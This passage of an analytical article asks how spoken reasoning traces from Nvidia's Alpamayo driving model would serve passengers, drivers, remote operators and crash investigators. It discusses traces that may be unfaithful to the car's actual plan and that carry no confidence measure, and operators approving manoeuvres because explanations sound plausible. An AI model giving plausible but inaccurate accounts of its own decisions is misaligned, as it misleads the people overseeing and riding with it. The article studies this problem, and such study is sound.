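That is better than zero, but with only 17 unsafe paths, the difference could easily be due to chance. The reader would still have accepted more than half of the unsafe paths. Checking the words against the planned path would help, but a passenger sees the path only as the car moves. The people who labelled those plans could take their time over the video, so someone in a moving car would probably do worse.

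### How long a sentence takes

At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, saying "nudge left due to the stopped truck" takes 2.8 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 39 metres, and a model that plans ten times a second makes 28 new plans. Before the voice finishes, the truck may have driven off and the model's plan may no longer include the nudge. A car can't speak every trace, so it would need some way to choose which ones to speak.

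*When2Talk* (2026) examines when an in-car assistant should speak, wait or stay silent. Its review of earlier work lists perceived risk, timing and driving difficulty among the factors that affect how people judge an explanation. The passenger's activity also matters, since someone on a phone call will receive a spoken message differently from someone watching the road.

That review found that speech can increase trust in a car and make it seem more human. This could happen whether or not the reasons given are good. The review also found that telling people how uncertain the system is can help them judge its abilities more accurately. Alpamayo's traces contain no measure of confidence, so a car that reads them aloud normally gives passengers speech but doesn't tell them how uncertain the system is.

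### What different readers could do with it

A robotaxi passenger who hears "nudge left due to the stopped truck" can see the truck and stop wondering why the car is leaving its lane. For this, the explanation only has to match the scene and the car's movement. An unfaithful explanation does little immediate harm, unless the passenger believes it and so doesn't report a manoeuvre that felt wrong.

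A driver who must take over has a harder task, because before letting the car move left, they need to know whether a cyclist is coming up on that side. The trace doesn't mention one, which could mean the lane is clear, the model left the cyclist out as unimportant, or it missed the cyclist. A driver who takes the trace as a sign that the car has checked will be slower to look in the mirror. The safest way to use the trace is as a prompt to look left, but even this fails if the car's path goes right instead.

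Remote operators, who help driverless cars from a control room, might gain the most from explanations. If a car has stopped behind the truck, an operator can check the camera feed to see whether the truck is parked or just waiting at a red light before deciding whether to approve the manoeuvre. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that revealing perception errors could help remote operators recognise when to take control and help developers improve the system. The specific wording that made passengers anxious may therefore suit an operator. But an operator who handles many cars may start approving manoeuvres because the explanations sound plausible, without checking the video.

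A crash investigator can treat a reasoning trace as a lead and test it, but the public can't. After a crash, people may read one trace in a company's statement without the video, the planned path or the traces from the seconds before. The company also chooses which trace to release. A trace that mentions a stopped truck would make the manoeuvre sound reasonable, but it would give readers little idea of how often the car makes such a manoeuvre safely.

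There is no public sign that any product shows Alpamayo's traces to passengers, although Nvidia promotes that use. Explaining a car's behavior to the people inside is not a new idea, since Kaufman and colleagues note that Tesla and Waymo already have displays of this general kind. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, praises Mercedes's current system for letting drivers nudge the car through awkward situations. A driver about to do that would benefit from knowing which way the car will move.

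Mercedes and Nvidia also plan limousines that use Alpamayo software and Halos to drive themselves without supervision in set conditions (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). Their passengers would be an obvious audience for spoken reasons. Until someone studies them, the evidence on how people might respond to Alpamayo's explanations comes from other systems, mostly in simulators and videos. *What and When to Explain?*, which evaluated visual explanations on real roads, recommends testing such explanations with the people who will use them.
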